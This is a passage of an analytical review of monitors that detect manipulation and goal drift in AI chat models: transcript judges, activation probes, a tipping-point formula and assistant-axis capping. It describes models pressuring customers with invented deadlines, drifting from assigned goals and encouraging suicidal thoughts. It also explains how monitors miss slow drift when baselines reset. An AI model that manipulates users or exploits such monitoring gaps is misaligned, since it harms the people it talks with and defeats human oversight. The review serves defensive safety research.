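Restarting from a clean context removes the manipulative replies from the model's input. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that a correction can slow drift but not reverse it, because the earlier text stays in the context and keeps affecting later replies. Shnaidman's experiments partly support this, since deleting the history restored normal answers much more reliably than retracting a false claim. But the argument does not always hold, because GPT-5.1 returned to its assigned goal without any deletion after being given a trading history that showed drift.

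*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports tests in which users asked a model about videos over several turns. Hiding the model's earlier replies raised the accuracy of its final answer by 6 to 12 percentage points, and hiding them only at the last turn worked about as well as hiding them throughout. For the model, at least, a late restart may therefore work as well as an early one.

A full restart also deletes useful facts and any promises the model has made. Removing only the replies after the estimated start of the escalation might be enough, since most single replies made no difference when Li and colleagues blanked them. In the six-reply example, this would keep the first three. The customer's messages may still refer to the invented deadline, though, and the customer may still believe in it, so a restart should come with a correction.

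**Calling a person** makes sense when the possible harm is serious and the monitor's confidence is fairly high. Someone must be available to act. Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on Allan Brooks's ChatGPT transcript afterwards, and they flagged many of ChatGPT's messages, but this was too late to help him. A reviewer also needs the relevant replies and the reason for the alarm, not just a score. Mishra and colleagues propose a short record that lists which signals rose and summarises the conversation, without revealing the thresholds to people who might try to evade them.

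The same researchers recommend starting with a warning, then adding confirmations or a stricter model, and finally ending the session. For a persuasive AI, a low threshold could trigger a reminder to the model, and a higher one could trigger a note to the customer and a pause in the conversation. Most false alarms would then lead only to the milder measures. Nobody has tested such a sequence on a manipulative model.

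### Cost, privacy and drift across sessions

A judge that rereads the whole transcript after every reply needs more computation as the conversation grows. Over 10 exchanges it reads 55 exchanges in total, counting repeats, and over 100 it reads 5,050. A monitor can avoid this rereading by keeping a running state that it updates each turn. *DeepContext*, which does this, took 19 milliseconds per turn, while Granite Guardian, a language model for safety checks, took 125. A monitor with a small network can still be slow if its inputs take long to compute. CRA-Net itself needs only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but computing its three signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn, rising to 1,743 at 128 turns, because the software recalculates them from the growing transcript.

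Speed matters most if the monitor has to stop a message before the person reads it. A monitor that comments afterwards can take longer, but it lets the manipulative message through.

Every transcript monitor also reads private conversations, which may include details of a customer's health or debts. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running the warden on a local model, and the small Gemma model performed well enough to make this realistic. Albrethsen and colleagues propose keeping the hidden state as an audit trail instead of the full text. This stores less data, but the state still comes from what a particular person wrote, so an operator should not treat it as anonymous.

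Privacy is hardest to protect when drift happens over several sessions, as in the fitness tracker conversation. Suppose a persuader's replies score 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 every day, so that the cumulative sum ends the first day at 3. A monitor that resets the sum to 0 each morning never raises an alarm, but one that carries it over raises one at the third reply on the second day.

A monitor can also miss slow drift if it resets the tolerated level each day to the previous day's average score. If the persuader's scores rise by 0.5 a day and it sends seven replies a day, the excess over that level adds up to only 3.5 each day, even after ten days, when the scores have risen by 5 points. A fixed baseline from the first sessions would make the rise detectable.

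The test conversations for these monitors were too short to show how well either remedy works. Conversations in the main test of Conversational Risk Accumulation had eight user messages, and the longest attack in the *DeepContext* test had 49 turns. Carrying a score from one session to the next also requires linking a person's conversations over weeks or months. An operator could store only the running sum and the baseline, but a reviewer would then have no transcript to check when the alarm went off.

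## Monitors that read the model's internal activity

A transcript monitor can score a reply only after the model has written some of it. An operator that runs the model on its own computers can also monitor the numbers the model computes as it reads the conversation and writes its answer. This can take very little computation, and in principle it could reveal a change of tactics before the customer sees it.

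### Activations and linear probes

Activations are the numbers in a model's internal state, which each layer updates at every token. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, has 5,120 activations in each layer's state. Activations carry information the model can use to predict the next token, such as the topic and tone of the text.

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "persuaded" or "not persuaded", from these numbers. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability:

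*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*))

Suppose there are two activations, with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant is −1. After one message, the activations are 0.5 and 1, so the sum is 0.25 and the probability is 56%. After the next message, they are 2 and −1, so the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 82%.

To train a probe, researchers record the model's activations for labelled conversations and adjust the probe's weights until its probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The model does not change. For Pythia-12B, one probe reading takes about 5,000 multiplications, compared with the roughly 12 billion the model already performs for every token.

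### Probes for persuasion

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 for each label. One probe predicts whether the persuasion has succeeded. Another predicts whether the persuader is appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. Five more each predict whether the target scores high or low on one personality trait, such as agreeableness or neuroticism.

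Llama only read these dialogues and wrote none of them, so the probes show how a reader represents a persuasive conversation. Like a transcript monitor, they don't measure what happens inside the persuader.

The researchers tested the probes on two sets of dialogues. DailyPersuasion contains conversations between GPT-based agents, usually about ten messages long. PersuasionForGood contains conversations, averaging 20 messages, in which one person asks another to donate to charity. Persuasion succeeded in most of the original dialogues, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more dialogues in which it failed.

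On DailyPersuasion, the success probe separated the two outcomes perfectly by the second-to-last message. On PersuasionForGood, it performed best at messages 8, 10 and 12, when people typically say whether they will donate, and worse after that. Asking Llama directly for a verdict produced nearly the same peaks at about the same messages. Both methods therefore seem to detect a decision after the target announces it, rather than predict it.

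One person who refused to donate wrote, "I choose my own charities independently", and the probe's estimated probability of success dropped sharply. It rose again at the end, when the two people wished each other a nice day, apparently because the probe registered friendliness as agreement.

No method was best for every personality trait. Very low agreeableness or very high neuroticism scores at messages 3 to 5 identified many of the people who would refuse, with few false alarms, but very high agreeableness or very low neuroticism scores did not identify donors well. One person's agreeableness score fell after they asked a clarifying question, so the probe may measure the mood of the conversation more than the person's character.

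Probes ran much faster than prompting, especially when the researchers wanted a score for every message or token. However, the timings don't include the time needed to produce the activations. This adds no extra work if the operator attaches the probe to the model that writes the replies, since that model produces them anyway. If the probe uses activations from a separate model that reads the conversation, the operator has to run that model too.

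### Strategy curves over a conversation

The accuracy of the strategy probe is harder to establish because judges disagree about the labels. GPT-4 and a human annotator reached a kappa of only 0.33 on strategies in PersuasionForGood. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1-Nano as a reference. At each message, they averaged the probabilities of the three strategies across dialogues and measured the distance from GPT-4.1-Nano's average. The probe's average was closer than a prompted Llama's at most points.

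Matching an average is a weak test because errors can cancel out. If one dialogue relies on emotion and another on credibility, a probe that swaps the two labels gets both wrong but the average right. The probe may also resemble GPT-4.1-Nano because a related model wrote the probe's training dialogues.

The averages form a curve for each strategy. Appeals to credibility dominated through most of the conversation, and appeals to logic never did. GPT-4.1-Nano rated emotion highest in the first three messages, probably because it counted greetings as emotional appeals. The probe's curves zigzagged because it scored the target's messages as well as the persuader's. The curves were smooth and close to the reference when only the persuader's messages were included.

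After message 23, emotional appeals became the most common strategy according to all three methods. Only a small share of the dialogues lasted that long, so the end of the curve describes a different group of people from the middle, and the shift may reflect that difference rather than tactical escalation. If 10 of 200 persuaders relied on emotion from start to finish, and only their dialogues continued past message 23, the average would turn emotional at that point even though nobody had changed tactics. Plotting the long dialogues separately, from their first message, would test this explanation. Goodbyes may also add to the effect if the classifiers count them as emotional, as GPT-4.1-Nano seems to have done with greetings.

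Even a real shift would say little about goal drift in models, because the persuaders in PersuasionForGood were people.

### A formula for when output turns bad

In October 2026, news reports such as Townsend's *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad* described a formula that uses a model's activations to forecast bad output. The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University published the study in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. Two preprints from the same year set out the mathematics and the tests.

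In the first, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), Johnson and Huo derive the formula from a simplified version of a model's attention heads. They begin with six good and six bad phrases on a topic, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". Let *G* be the average activations for the good phrases, *B* the average for the bad ones, and *C* the average for the conversation so far. The dot product *C*·*G* multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. In the simplified model, the next piece of text is good if the current state has a larger dot product with *G* than with *B*. The number of good pieces before the first bad one is approximately

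*N* = (*C*·*G* − *C*·*B*) / (*G*·*B* − *G*·*G*) × e^(*C*·*G* − *G*·*G*),

rounded up. There are three cases.

| Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|
| *C*·*B* is larger than *C*·*G* | Bad output immediately |
| *C*·*G* is larger than *C*·*B*, and *G*·*B* is larger than *G*·*G* | *N* good pieces, then bad output |
| *C*·*G* is larger than *C*·*B*, and *G*·*G* is larger than *G*·*B* | Good output throughout |

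For example, let *C* be (0.4, −0.6), *G* be (0.8, 0) and *B* be (0.9, 0.5). The conversation starts on the good side, because *C*·*G* is 0.32 and *C*·*B* is only 0.06. But *G*·*B* is 0.72 and *G*·*G* is 0.64, so every good piece the model adds moves the state slightly towards the bad side. The formula gives 0.26/0.08 × e^(−0.32) ≈ 2.36, so the output turns bad after three good pieces. For a longer history, the numerator becomes a sum over all the earlier pieces, and text that resembles the bad phrases makes the output turn bad sooner.

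Johnson and Huo first tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, then added Pythia-12B in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026). Each model received three loaded questions, such as "Are vaccines dangerous?" For the first six models, the formula correctly forecast in 16 of 18 cases whether bad output would come immediately or later. Always answering "immediately" would have been right in 13 of those 18. For all seven models, the formula was right in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 if two borderline cases are left out.

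The researchers used the same phrases and the same layer for every model and did not tune the formula to the results, so these are true forecasts. However, the test is partly circular. To make a forecast, they let the model generate one token and check whether the new state is closer to *B* than to *G*. If it is, they forecast immediate bad output. They then define the observed change as the first token at which the same comparison favours *B*. When that is the first token generated, the forecast is correct by definition. This appears to account for 13 of the 16 correct forecasts for the small models, which leaves three correct out of the five cases where the change came later.

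In a separate check based on the meaning of the text, Claude labelled 704 generated sentences as good or bad, and human labels agreed completely. Claude's labels matched the geometric ones in 16 of 18 cases. Both mismatches involved negation, because "The Earth is not flat" has nearly the same words as "The Earth is flat". The same problem would affect a monitor for sales pressure, which has to tell "You don't need to decide tonight" from "You need to decide tonight". Claude's labels also counted off-topic and garbled sentences as bad, so they did not measure harmfulness alone.

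All of these tests concern a single response. To study long conversations, Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from the logs of 19 users with delusional chats, collected by Moore and colleagues, and looked for what predicted the next bad message. A larger share of bad messages earlier in the conversation multiplied the odds by 4.7, and a bad message from the user just before multiplied them by 2.7. Conversation length had no detectable effect (a factor of 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.17).

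The researchers say they derived this pattern from *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), an earlier version of their theory, which they posted eleven months before the logs appeared. But the analysis used existing message labels, not activations, so it does not test the formula's geometry. A persistent topic could also explain the pattern, as in Mehta and colleagues' analysis of the same logs. Johnson and Huo argue that a persistent topic would make the two factors about equal, but the size of each factor also depends on the scale of its predictor. The absence of a length effect is more useful for studying drift, since it is evidence that the content of the history matters more than the number of messages.

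### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) depart from their usual character as helpful assistants. Each model answered the same 240 questions as itself and in up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a demon. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant to get a direction, which they called the assistant axis. A new reply's position on the axis is the dot product of its activations with that direction. A low value means the model has moved away from its usual character.

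The researchers then had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with programming or writing. They moved steadily away from it when a user worked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI is self-aware. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

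The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, not on the previous position. That would be evidence against drift that builds on itself. But a single message often reveals the conversation's subject, such as programming or grief, so differences between subjects may account for some of the 53% to 77%. Sending the same message after two different histories would isolate the effect of the history.

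The researchers gave models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The farther the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful answers rarely followed replies near the assistant end. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers, so the axis measures how far a model has moved from the assistant but not what kind of character it has moved toward.

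Lu and colleagues also used the axis to correct the models while they were running. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position *τ*. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0).

With *τ* = 5, a reply at position 3 moves up to 5, while one at position 7 stays where it is. Unlike a reminder, this adjustment adds nothing to the transcript. It also leaves the model's earlier messages in place.

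The researchers applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts designed to make a model adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and performance did not drop on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the best settings using these same tests, so the reduction may be slightly overstated.

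Those prompts did not involve long conversations. The evidence on correcting drift comes from selected cases. In one, Llama talked with a simulated user in distress, moved down the axis over the conversation, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, while capping led to safer replies. Capping is therefore a promising response to drift in emotional conversations, but these cases cannot show how often it works.

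A model may persuade without leaving its usual character. Consultants are near the assistant end of the axis, and a model can announce a false midnight deadline in a consultant's calm, professional tone. An operator may also ask for a lively sales character from the start, which could lower the model's position on the axis before any drift occurs. Lu and colleagues did not test sales conversations, so a shop would first have to measure its own assistant's normal range.

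### Detecting manipulation from activations

None of these studies shows that an internal monitor detects manipulation earlier than a transcript monitor does. Lu and colleagues averaged activations over whole replies, so each reply was already written before they could compute the average. Johnson and Huo's forecast needs only one generated token, but they tested it on small models answering single questions. Here too, a fair comparison would need both kinds of monitor to have the same false alarm rate.

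A more immediate obstacle is that a shop using a commercial model over the internet usually receives only text, so the model's developer would have to run the probe and share the score. Johnson and Huo had the same problem with ChatGPT and could only compare their theory with published rates of harmful answers. A separate open model can process the transcript instead, as Llama did in the persuasion study, but it cannot reveal what the persuader is about to write. Probes also have to be retrained for each new model, because the same position in the list of activations can represent something different in another model.

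Probes often learn from labels or dialogues that another language model produced, and they can reproduce its mistakes. If an LLM judge labels every emotional message as guilt-tripping, a probe trained on those labels will flag ordinary sympathy. Because the probe takes little compute, it can run on every message and repeat the mistake throughout. Checking it against the same judge will not reveal the problem.

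The persuasion probes also don't distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. In the water filter conversation, an honest laboratory report that convinces the customer should raise the success score, while an appeal to guilt that the customer rejects should lower it. The strategy probe would likely classify a real laboratory report and an invented one the same way, since both are appeals to credibility.

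A probe for manipulation would need training examples that differ only in the manipulation. For example, the same model could sell the same filter to the same customer twice, once citing a real deadline from the shop's instructions and once citing an invented one. The two messages might be identical, so a monitor with only the dialogue could not tell them apart. The model's activations might differ, because its input includes the shop's instructions. But a transcript monitor with those instructions could check the deadline against them, and the probe would have to outperform that monitor to justify access to the model's activations.
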